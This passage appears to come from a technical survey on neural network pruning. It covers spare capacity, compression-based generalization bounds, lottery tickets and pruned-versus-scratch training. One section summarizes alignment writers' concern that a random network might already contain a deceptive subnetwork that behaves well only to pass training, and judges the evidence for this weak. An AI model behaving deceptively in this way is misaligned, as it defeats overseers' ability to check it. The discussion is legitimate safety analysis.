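If a task needs a certain number of units, most units added beyond that number should be surplus. Casper and colleagues tested this by training networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their standard width. They used ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and small networks on artificial data. The widest Inception-v3 models did not fit on their hardware, so they widened a single layer instead. Accuracy on new images stayed level or rose as the networks got wider.

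To measure prunable units, the researchers switched off randomly chosen units in increasing numbers and counted how many of the network's answers on the test images changed. They recorded the proportion of units they could switch off before 20% of the answers changed, taking the best of three random draws. They compared the answers with the intact network's answers rather than the correct labels. This is a stricter test than accuracy, because a damaged network can make different mistakes and still get the same score.

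To measure redundant units, the researchers recorded each layer's activity across the test images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in that activity. If 30 combinations account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 units, the layer counts as having 70 redundant units.

They report the gain, which is the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that surplus units remain the same fraction of the network. Casper and colleagues show that an untrained network with random weights also has an expected gain of 2. In trained networks the gain was above 2 in all but two cases, which were redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 trained on random labels.

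However, Casper and colleagues found throughout that the number of useful units also grew, but less than doubled, when the width doubled. For example, suppose a layer has 100 units, 50 of them surplus, and doubling its width multiplies the surplus by 2.2. The wider layer has 200 units, 110 of them surplus, so the number of useful units rises from 50 to 90. The task therefore does not fix how many units a network uses, contrary to the simplest version of the spare-capacity explanation.

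A wide network can need all of its units even when a narrow one could do the same job. Casper and colleagues describe a dataset in which the correct label equals the first input, and also equals 1 exactly when an odd number of the other $N$ inputs are 1. A network needs only one unit if that unit's output depends on the first input. A network could instead use $2^N$ units, each responding to one pattern of the other inputs, and would then need every one of them. The surplus that Casper and colleagues measured therefore reflects the kind of network that training tends to produce.

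The form that spare capacity takes depends on details unrelated to the task. In AlexNet, the variance of the random starting weights produced the trade-off between prunable and redundant units. Drawing those weights from a uniform instead of a bell-shaped distribution made little difference. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, all standard ways to discourage overfitting, had only modest effects.

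Both kinds of unit also appeared in networks that Casper and colleagues trained on random labels. At standard width and above, these networks memorized at least 99% of the labels, and the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. A network can therefore have surplus units even if it has learned nothing that applies to new images.

These measurements are rough. Changing 20% of the answers is considerable damage. On the other hand, more units could be removed if they were chosen carefully rather than at random. Principal component analysis also counts a nearly inactive unit as redundant, because it adds little variation, and ignores small variations that later layers may depend on.

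Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Model Pruning*, propose a way to estimate the surplus in a single network without training others for comparison. They give each of the $N$ weights or units an importance score, divide the scores by their total to get shares $\omega_i$, and keep the highest-scoring

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

components, rounded down. Four equal scores give 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1. On CIFAR-10, the rule removed 62% of AlexNet and 59% of VGG-16, and the loss fell slightly in both.

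The rule is useful for choosing a sparsity, but it is a poor measure of spare capacity. If the scores are weight magnitudes and the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $2/\pi$ of the total. Under the rule, 36% of the weights in an untrained network with this distribution would count as unnecessary.

### Short descriptions and performance on new examples

Networks with far more weights than training examples can memorize random labels, yet with correct labels they usually do well on new examples, which is called generalization. One proposed reason is that what they have learned is much simpler than their size suggests. A standard bound makes this precise. If $C$ bits are enough to describe a network, and its training set has $m$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

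$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Researchers must fix the scheme for turning bits into networks before they see the data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) outlines the reasoning behind bounds of this type, which takes three steps:

1. Choose one network without looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$.
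2. Training does look at the data, so the bound must hold for every network it could have chosen. Allow a network with a description of $C$ bits a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-C}$. If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$.
3. Set $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta\,2^{-C}$ and solve for $\epsilon$, which gives the square root.

Suppose a network has 10 million weights, the training set has 10 million examples, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The table shows how much the square root adds to the training error.

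| Description of the network | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight at 32 bits | 320 million | 3.33 |
| 90% sparsity, surviving weights at 32 bits | 36.7 million | 1.13 |
| 90% sparsity, surviving weights at 8 bits | 12.7 million | 0.66 |
| A much shorter description | 1 million | 0.19 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the first two rows guarantee nothing. The sparse descriptions include about 4.7 million bits to record which weights survive. Even 90% sparsity therefore doesn't by itself explain good generalization in this example, and a useful guarantee requires much stronger compression.

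### Guarantees for actual networks

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) looked for short descriptions of a trained VGG-19 image network by adding noise to its layers. The noise faded as it passed through later layers, so a rough copy of each layer's weights should be good enough, because its small errors should fade too. To make the copy, they multiplied each weight matrix, entry by entry, with random matrices of +1s and −1s, summed the entries of each product, and kept only these sums, from which they could rebuild an approximate matrix.

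They estimated that a late layer with 2.36 million weights had only about 23,000 effective ones, or 1%. For the first layer, the estimate was 95% of the actual number of weights. For two other early layers it was several times the actual number, so the method found no saving in those two. When Han and colleagues pruned VGG-16, the large late layers likewise lost far more than the first. The estimates leave out constants and factors for depth, so they show where the savings are but do not guarantee a particular error rate.

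Their proof also covers only the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, later extended it to the original one.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first meaningful guarantees for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers, rather than compressing a finished model. These numbers determined how the weights in the attention layers and the last layer moved from their random starting values, while the other weights did not change. Only this smaller set needs describing, because anyone can regenerate the starting values from a known random seed.

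Under the resulting bound, the compressed model picks the wrong next token at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. Its loss is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. For an ordinary GPT-2, the loss bound was 70.76, which is worse than guessing. Yet the ordinary model did much better in practice, with a loss of 4.35 bits per token on new text (a perplexity of about 20), compared with 10.53 (nearly 1,500) for the compressed model. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text, so its guarantee does little to explain why good language models work.

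Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe much better models in few bits by recording how to train them. The method uses two networks, a teacher that learns from real data and a student that generates its own training text:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches using a known random seed.
2. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, so that the accepted text looks like the teacher's own output.
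3. The description records only the number of that candidate, and the student trains on it.

When teacher and student make similar predictions, an early candidate is usually acceptable, so its number is short. The length of the number at each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much they differ. Anyone with the numbers can repeat the training without the teacher and get exactly the same student.

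For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the description took about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models. For models with a billion weights, the guarantees were better than any possible with 4-bit weights, even if rounding to 4 bits did no damage. Larger models also needed shorter descriptions than smaller ones to reach the same loss, although they had up to a hundred times as many weights.

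This is perhaps the best evidence that large networks learn something much simpler than their size allows. However, the description covers the student, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues also attribute part of the larger models' advantage to the extra computation used to rebuild them.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in image networks. A measure of description length based on the course of training had a correlation above 0.9 with generalization error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

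### Why duplicates make a network easier to describe

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives one reason why a network's description can be shorter than its number of weights suggests. A description only has to specify the weights closely enough to keep the loss within some small amount $\epsilon$ of its minimum. The more settings of the weights meet that condition, the fewer bits it takes to specify one. For small $\epsilon$, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient, so the number of bits grows roughly as $\lambda \log_2(1/\epsilon)$. In a network with $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$ if every small change to the weights raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change, but duplication in the network makes $\lambda$ smaller.

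In the earlier example, two units, A and B, carry the same signal to an output. If their output weights are $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2$, which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The pairs of weights with loss below $\epsilon$ form a thin strip along a line, and the strip's area shrinks as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The learning coefficient is therefore ½, the same as for a single unit with one weight, so the duplicate unit adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

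That is true at every point along the line, including the pair with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, where deleting B alone ruins the output. So a low learning coefficient means that a short description exists, but not that any particular weight is safe to delete.

### How much information a weight can store

Another way to look for spare capacity is to measure how much a network can store and compare that with what its task requires. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The place of work was the city of the employer's headquarters, and the researchers drew the other details at random from fixed lists. Excluding the name, each person's details contain about 47 bits of information, so the researchers could calculate how much a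 model must have stored to recall them.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of factual information per weight after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing each fact 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues instead trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits a trained model saved in encoding its training strings. The total rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

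The figure varies with the task and the model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorized random labels stored about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives at least 2 bits per weight for small sets of weights added to one existing model to adapt it. In all these experiments, most of the 16 or 32 bits typically used for each weight stored no information about the data. This spare precision is a better explanation for why rounding works than for why pruning does.

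These estimates help explain why Casper and colleagues found surplus units even in networks trained on random labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and memorizing one of ten labels for each takes at most about 166,000 bits. The second layer alone of their standard AlexNet has about 614,000 weights. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, a figure that comes from a different kind of network, that layer could hold about three times as much as the task requires.

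Large language models are different because they cannot memorize all their training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the data. Whether it has spare capacity therefore depends on how much of the data is worth learning. Qiu and colleagues' description of about 1 bit per weight suggests that models trained on 20 tokens per weight are not full. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight and is probably much fuller.

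Suppose a model stores 2 bits of facts per weight, and no model can store more. If the spare-capacity explanation is right, deleting half the model's weights should lose about half the facts, however carefully anyone chooses the weights or retrains the rest. A model of the same size that stores few facts should lose a much smaller share of them.

### Compressible networks without idle weights

A network can have a very short description and still need all its weights. For example, a unit that averages 1,000 inputs gives each one a weight of 0.001. One number describes all the weights, but deleting 900 of them cuts the output to about a tenth. Multiplying the remaining weights by ten restores the usual level, but the output then depends on only 100 inputs and will be wrong whenever their average differs from that of the other 900.

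Most of the compressed networks in this section have a short description but are not sparse. Denil and colleagues filled in weights from neighbouring weights, and Arora and colleagues rebuilt whole matrices from a few totals. Neither method sets most of the weights to zero. Qiu and colleagues point out that a network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples must also have a short description, though its weights are typically not sparse.

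Evidence from compression therefore supports the claim that networks are larger than they need to be, but it doesn't fully explain why pruning works. Spare capacity makes pruning possible only if deleting weights can remove it, either directly or after the remaining weights adjust. Wanda's results at 50% sparsity show that much of the spare capacity in some language models can be removed by deleting weights.

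### Smaller size or longer training

Pruned networks sometimes do better than the originals on new examples. Hassibi and Stork, and later Han and colleagues, took this as a sign that the original network was too large and had overfitted, or learned accidental details of its training examples. If they were right, the improvement would be direct evidence that the original's spare capacity was harmful.

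Repeated pruning makes a network smaller, but it also involves training it for much longer, with the step size returning to a high value after each round. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) separates these effects by running the same training schedule without deleting any weights. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the full-size network did as well as every pruned version that kept more than 1% of its weights. On all five standard image tasks tested, the full-size network trained this way matched or beat the best pruned network.

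When the labels are correct, then, the improvement from pruning is not evidence that the original network was too large. At least for these tasks, the result removes the argument that pruning helps by preventing overfitting. It isn't evidence against spare capacity in general, because a network with a few per cent of its weights still performed as well as the full one.

The smaller size of pruned networks did matter when Jin and colleagues gave some of the training images wrong labels. Longer training without pruning then did worse than pruning in 9 of 13 comparisons, and for VGG-16 the gap ranged from 3.6 to 34.2 percentage points. Ordinary networks with fewer units per layer were also less affected by the wrong labels, which suggests that having fewer weights produced the benefit.

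The full VGG-16 had fitted the wrong labels almost as closely as the correct ones. Its average loss was 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the mislabelled images, depending on how many there were. In the best pruned networks, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97. The full network had therefore been using the extra weights to memorize mistakes, and removing them made it more accurate on new images.

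## The view that the extra weights are needed only for training

Jin and colleagues compared pruned networks with full-size networks that had trained for just as long. The view that the extra weights are needed only for training depends on a different comparison, between a pruned network and one that was small from the start. Han and colleagues had already advised against giving pruned layers new random weights, because retraining then failed to find a good solution.

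A tiny network shows how extra weights could be needed only for training. Suppose the task is to output the input $x$, which is always positive, and the network has one hidden unit that computes $a\max(0, wx)$. If $w$ starts out negative, the unit outputs zero for every example and both gradients are zero, so training never changes either weight. Half of all random starts fail this way. In a network with ten such units, the chance that all ten are stuck is about 1 in 1,000. Training can adjust any units that aren't stuck, and deleting the stuck ones afterwards doesn't change the network's output.

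### Resetting the surviving weights

Frankle and Carbin's experiment in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* tests whether a sparse network can train without the extra weights. It has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of its weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
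5. Repeat from step 2 with the sparser network until it reaches the target sparsity.

The result is a mask $m$, which records the surviving positions, and a sparse starting point $m \odot \theta_0$. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 15 rounds leave $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%. The sparse network is a winning ticket if, trained alone, it reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

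In a digit-reading network with 266,000 weights, the ticket that kept 21% of them reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of the weights left, test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6% left, it matched that of the full network. Small image networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained more. At best, their tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were over 3 percentage points more accurate.

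Frankle and Carbin also kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. With 21% of the weights left, this network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its best loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. Networks with randomly chosen masks also learned more slowly and less well as they became sparser. Frankle and Carbin found that the ticket's weights changed more during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the explanation that they started close to their trained values.

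These results show that a sparse network can train alone, so the extra weights are not always needed. However, the experiment finds the right sparse network only by training the large one, often many times. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that training picks out a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. If they are right, the extra weights are like the stuck units in the ten-unit network, which improved the odds of success when no one yet knew which units would work.

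### Rewinding to an early training step

The experiment failed on larger networks under standard training settings. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, traced the failure to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They pruned 95% of VGG-16 and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. With an initial learning rate of 0.01, the original starting weights gave 92.58% accuracy and new random ones gave 91.83%. With the usual rate of 0.1, the figures were 93.18% and 93.05%. The original starting weights therefore helped only at the lower learning rate, which produced less accurate networks.

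Frankle and Carbin answered that new random weights suffice only up to a certain sparsity. Using warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 at up to 98.5% sparsity. Networks with the same masks but new random weights did much worse. But they found no winning tickets in their deeper residual network at its original learning rate.

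*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) fixed this by changing step 4. It rewound the surviving weights to their values from an early training step, instead of their starting values. On ImageNet, this produced sparse networks that outperformed the originals, whereas networks reset to their starting values lost accuracy at any level of pruning.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explained why a little training makes the difference. Two training runs can diverge even from identical weights, because the examples arrive in random order and the software alters the images at random. The researchers copied a network at step $k$, trained the copies to the end with different random orders, and mixed the resulting weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ in varying proportions. If $E(W)$ is the error rate of a network with weights $W$,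 the error barrier between the two is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

Suppose each trained copy misclassifies 8% of images. If every mixture of the two also misclassifies 8%, the barrier is zero and the copies are linearly mode connected, meaning a straight line of equally good networks joins them. If the halfway mixture misclassifies 90%, the barrier is at least 82 percentage points and the copies have reached separate solutions. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 points as zero.

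Only the small digit-reading network passed this test from its random starting weights. For the others, mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing. The table shows how much training each network needed before its copies ended up connected.

| Network and data | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% of training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
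| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

At very high sparsity, the pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if the researchers rewound them to about this point or later. This makes sense because the mask comes from one particular solution. A new training run that starts before the network has settled may reach a different solution, for which the mask keeps the wrong weights, while runs that start later all end in the region that the mask fits. The settings that had made the original experiment work, a lower learning rate or warmup, also made the pruned networks settle from the start. The relationship is less consistent at milder sparsities. In ResNet-20, the point where the network settled coincided with the earliest rewinding point that worked only when between 13% and 51% of the weights remained.

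In the same experiments, VGG-16 could lose more than 80% of its weights at random and still train to full accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-20, which is far smaller, could lose only about 20%. With well-chosen masks, VGG-16 could lose about 99% and ResNet-20 about 87%. At sparsities where a random mask works, the extra weights were not needed even for training. The training explanation matters at the higher sparsities, which only a well-chosen mask can reach.

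### What the full network passes on

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) used small networks to study what a sparse network needs from the full one to train well. They redrew the starting values of a ticket's surviving weights at random, shuffled them within each layer, or set them all to a constant size. Each change made the ticket train worse. When they repeated the changes but kept every weight's original sign, all three versions trained about as well as the original ticket. The signs of the starting weights therefore mattered much more than their exact sizes.

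Zhou and colleagues also tested whether deleted weights have to be zero. Freezing them at their starting values usually worked worse than setting them to zero. The best variant set a weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, which suggests that deletion helps partly by moving weights further in the direction training was already taking them. A good mask can also make an untrained network useful. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, they reached 80% by masking random weights, and 86% by also replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign. On CIFAR-10 the figures were only 24% and 41%.

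Two later papers extended the finding about signs to larger networks. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% sparsity, using masks, signs and magnitudes taken from earlier runs that had started with the full network. The mask and signs gave good results even with random magnitudes. Learned magnitudes with random signs barely improved on a random start. In *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), a mask with signs worked with any random magnitudes for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, up to about 90% sparsity.

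The mask and signs contain much less information than a full set of trained weights. At 90% sparsity, recording which weights survive takes about 0.47 bits per original weight, and recording their signs takes another 0.1 bits. But both the mask and the signs come from training that began with the full network, and in those runs the signs settled early. When *Sign-In to the Lottery* trained the same masks from new random weights, many signs were still flipping after the warmup. The extra weights may therefore help a network settle its signs, much as the ten-unit network needed at least one unit whose incoming weight started positive.

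A more deflationary answer is that a ticket leads training back to a solution that the full network has already found. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared rewound tickets with the pruned networks they came from. For a ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity on ImageNet, they found the following:

| Network | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the pruned network's |
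|---|---|---|
| The pruned network itself | 75.6% | |
| Ticket, rewound and retrained | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.2% | 20.3% |
| Different full networks, trained and pruned | 75.7% | 16.2% |

The retrained ticket agreed with the pruned network's answers much more often than equally accurate networks trained from other random starts did. Its weights were also about five times closer to the pruned network's than the weights of a network trained with the same mask from a random start. No error barrier lay on the line between the ticket and the pruned network, but one separated the pruned network from the solution reached from a random start.

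A winning ticket is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that small networks can reach good solutions on their own. Evci and colleagues also trained sparse networks with RigL, a method that regularly deletes small weights and activates connections with large gradients. RigL reached 74.4% on the same task without training the full network, although it needs about five times as many training steps to match a full network. Small networks seem to be hard to train largely because their connections are fixed. A large network starts with every connection, so the choice of which to keep can be made later. ELSA, described earlier, also allows deletions to be reversed.

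Even if a mask is specific to one solution, it might work from a different random start once it is reordered. The units in a layer have no natural order, so unit 3 in one trained network may do the job of unit 7 in another. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, reordered a ticket's mask to suit a new random start before training. The reordered masks gave significantly better results than the originals for VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A mask therefore contains information that carries over to other starting weights. However, the reordering relies on aligning trained networks, so it still requires training a full network.

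### Reading a ticket in a toy network

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied networks small enough to show what a ticket preserves. The networks evaluate logical formulas made of four-input clauses. A clause is true if all four of its inputs are true, and the formula is true if at least one clause is. A hidden unit can detect a clause by responding positively to each of its four inputs, so that their total is large only when all four are true.

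A matrix $C_0$ mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden layer's weights $W_1$, so a single weight in $W_1$ does not correspond to one input. The product $C_1 = W_1 C_0$ gives the effect of every original input on every hidden unit. Bebchuk and Shavit measure how close a unit is to detecting a clause by counting how many of the clause's four inputs have an effect that is too weak or has the wrong sign. A unit with effects of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.1, for instance, is one change away from being a detector.

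In a representative run, they trained the full network and kept the largest 25% of the weights in $W_1$:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 97.8% |
| Surviving weights at their trained values | 72.5% |
| Surviving weights at their starting values | 85.6% |
| Surviving weights after retraining from those values | 96.3% |

The mask worked better on the untrained weights than on the trained ones. Each entry of $C_1$ is a sum over many weights in $W_1$, so deleting some changes a unit's effects for all the inputs. Here the deletions turned many random patterns into working detectors. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket is a set of places in the network that are already nearly detectors and do not interfere too much with one another. Training strengthens some of these and discards others, mostly on units that many clauses compete for.

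This result partly supports Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that training selects among candidates present at the start. It also qualifies the finding that tickets relearn the pruned solution, because retraining in the toy network often put the detector for a clause on a different hidden unit from the one the full network had used. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to curing cancer in mice, and leave open whether it applies to larger networks that do more than compute logical formulas.

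### Subnetworks that need no training

Masks that make random weights useful led to a stronger claim. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network, without any training. This is known as the strong lottery ticket theorem. Their random network had to be larger than the target by a polynomial factor. Pensia, Rajput and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this greatly. For a target with $l$ layers of width $d$ and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, a random network with twice as many layers is enough if it is wider by a factor proportional to

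$$\log\frac{d\,l}{\varepsilon}$$

The theorem holds with high probability over the random weights, for bounded inputs and targets whose weights are not too large.

The proof replaces each weight of the target with a group of random units. Suppose the target multiplies a positive input $x$ by 0.40. A random unit with a positive incoming weight $b$ and an outgoing weight $a$ contributes $abx$ to the output, so it acts like a single weight of size $ab$. Suppose six such units happen to have these products:

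$$0.73,\quad -0.52,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.18,\quad 0.11,\quad 0.62$$

Keeping the units with products 0.62, 0.31 and −0.52 and deleting the rest gives a total of 0.41, so the group multiplies $x$ by 0.41. Units with negative incoming weights do the same for negative inputs. Finding a subset of numbers that adds up to a target is the subset-sum problem. Six units have 64 subsets, and every further unit doubles that number, so the number of units needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. The theorem follows from repeating this for every weight in every layer while controlling how the errors add up.

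The theorem is about random networks, and it does not explain how a trained network can lose 90% of its weights and still work. It shows that a good mask exists but not that gradient descent would find it, and subset-sum problems can be very hard to solve. The information about the task is also still stored, but in the mask instead of the weights. In the example, choosing among six units takes six bits, which is comparable to storing the weight 0.40 at low precision. The surviving subnetwork is no smaller than the target either, since three units replace one weight.

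### Whether learned algorithms exist at the start

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, became interested in the hypothesis because it seemed relevant to when a network acquires its algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo had summarized it as saying that a subnetwork already decent at the task exists at the start, and that training strengthens it and weakens everything else. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth doubted this strong version because he thought current networks were too small to contain, say, a circuit for recognizing dogs before training.

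Wentworth proposed a weaker version based on small changes to the weights. If training moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, the output is roughly

$$f(x, \theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)$$

The gradients in the second term exist before training, and training determines how they are combined. On this view, the network starts with a set of available changes rather than a finished algorithm. The approximation is most accurate when training changes the weights only slightly.

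In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Abram Demski considered what the strong version would mean for safety. One hope is to start with a harmless network and check throughout training that it has not become deceptive, meaning that it behaves well only to pass its training. If the random network already contains complete algorithms, one of them might be deceptive from the start, and training could strengthen it because it performs well.

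The experiments give limited support to this worry. Frankle and Carbin's tickets have to be trained, and their weights change a lot in the process. Zhou and colleagues applied masks taken from trained networks to random weights, and the resulting networks were moderately accurate on digits and poor on photographs. They also optimized masks directly on untrained weights, but that is itself a form of training, and it does not show that ordinary training would pick out the same subnetwork. The strong lottery ticket theorem also gives little support, because it applies to every target network of a given size. A large enough random network contains good, bad and useless algorithms, so finding one of them there is no evidence that training will produce it.

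### Pruned networks against small networks trained from scratch

A more direct test of the training explanation is to train a small network from random weights and compare it with a pruned network of the same size. Liu and colleagues did this for seven pruning methods, six of which remove whole units or blocks (structured pruning). They trained the small networks for either the same number of steps as the large network or, where practical, with about the same amount of computation. For structured pruning, the small networks matched or outperformed the pruned ones. On ImageNet, a pruned and retrained ResNet-34 reached 72.56% accuracy, while the same small network trained from scratch for longer reached 73.03%.

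For these methods, Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning is useful mainly for finding a good architecture, such as how many units each layer needs, and that the trained weights are not worth keeping. The result differed for unstructured pruning on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% accuracy after recovery training but only 74.91% when trained from scratch with the same mask.

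Others disputed the result for structured pruning. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) argued that Liu and colleagues had used an unsuitable learning-rate schedule for recovery training, and that with a better schedule the pruned ResNet-34 beat the network trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found that recovery training generally beat training from scratch, by a large margin on ImageNet. The outcome can evidently depend on the training settings used for each network.

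Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, repeated the comparison using language models. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its weights with one of six methods, and retrained the remaining weights, about 4.5 billion, on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks with the same shape or mask from random weights, on either the 50 billion retraining tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives the WikiText perplexity and the average accuracy on eight tasks.

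| Method | What it removes | Pruned | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Whole layers | 9.41, 64.4% | 10.77, 60.7% | 9.01, 66.2% |
| Minitron width | Units | 9.01, 66.3% | 11.17, 59.9% | 8.69, 67.5% |
| FLAP | Units and attention heads | 7.97, 66.5% | 11.34, 57.7% | 8.82, 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Units, guided by training | 8.63, 65.9% | 11.28, 58.4% | 8.85, 65.3% |
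| Wanda | Individual weights | 8.37, 68.1% | 10.66, 61.6% | 8.57, 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Individual weights | 8.44, 67.5% | 10.47, 61.9% | 8.59, 66.3% |

With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned model did better every time, as expected given that it had inherited 200 billion tokens of earlier training. This advantage usually shrank as training continued. For Minitron depth, the pruned model led by 10.9 percentage points after 10 billion tokens, 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. FLAP was an exception because, although its lead in accuracy shrank to 3.8 points, its lead in perplexity grew from 1.44 to 1.85 between 250 and 500 billion tokens.

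The head start also depends on how much of the original network is kept. When Minitron depth kept only 2 of the 32 layers, the pruned model was no better than one trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. A model of the same size made by removing units instead of layers still led by 5.1 points.

With 250 billion tokens, the models trained from scratch overtook both Minitron models. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can catch up with structured pruning but not with the removal of individual weights. Their results for FLAP and Sheared LLaMA don't fully support this, because both are structured methods and still beat the models trained from scratch on perplexity and average accuracy.

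Training on the same number of tokens can also take different amounts of computation. The original model needs nearly twice as much computation per token as one of the small dense models. Based on the operation counts reported by Xu and colleagues, the 250-billion-token from-scratch runs compared with structured pruning used only about 60% of the computation that went into training the original model, pruning it and retraining the result. The from-scratch runs would need around 400 billion tokens to match that total.

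If the pruned model still performed better than a small network given equal training computation, the extra weights would have helped training in a way that training the small network longer could not replace. If the small network performed as well, the extra weights would have been unnecessary even for training, as the spare-capacity explanation suggests. Neither result would show whether the original network contained overlapping mechanisms.

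For the two Minitron models, the small networks trained from scratch did better than the pruned ones despite using less computation, so the extra weights brought no advantage. For the other two structured methods, the closest comparison is the scratch run on 500 billion tokens, which used about 20 to 25% more computation than the pruning route. For the Sheared LLaMA design, this run reached a perplexity of 8.30, better than the pruned model's 8.63. For the FLAP design, it reached 8.28, worse than the pruned model's 7.97. FLAP is therefore the only one of the four structured methods for which the large network seems to have helped training.

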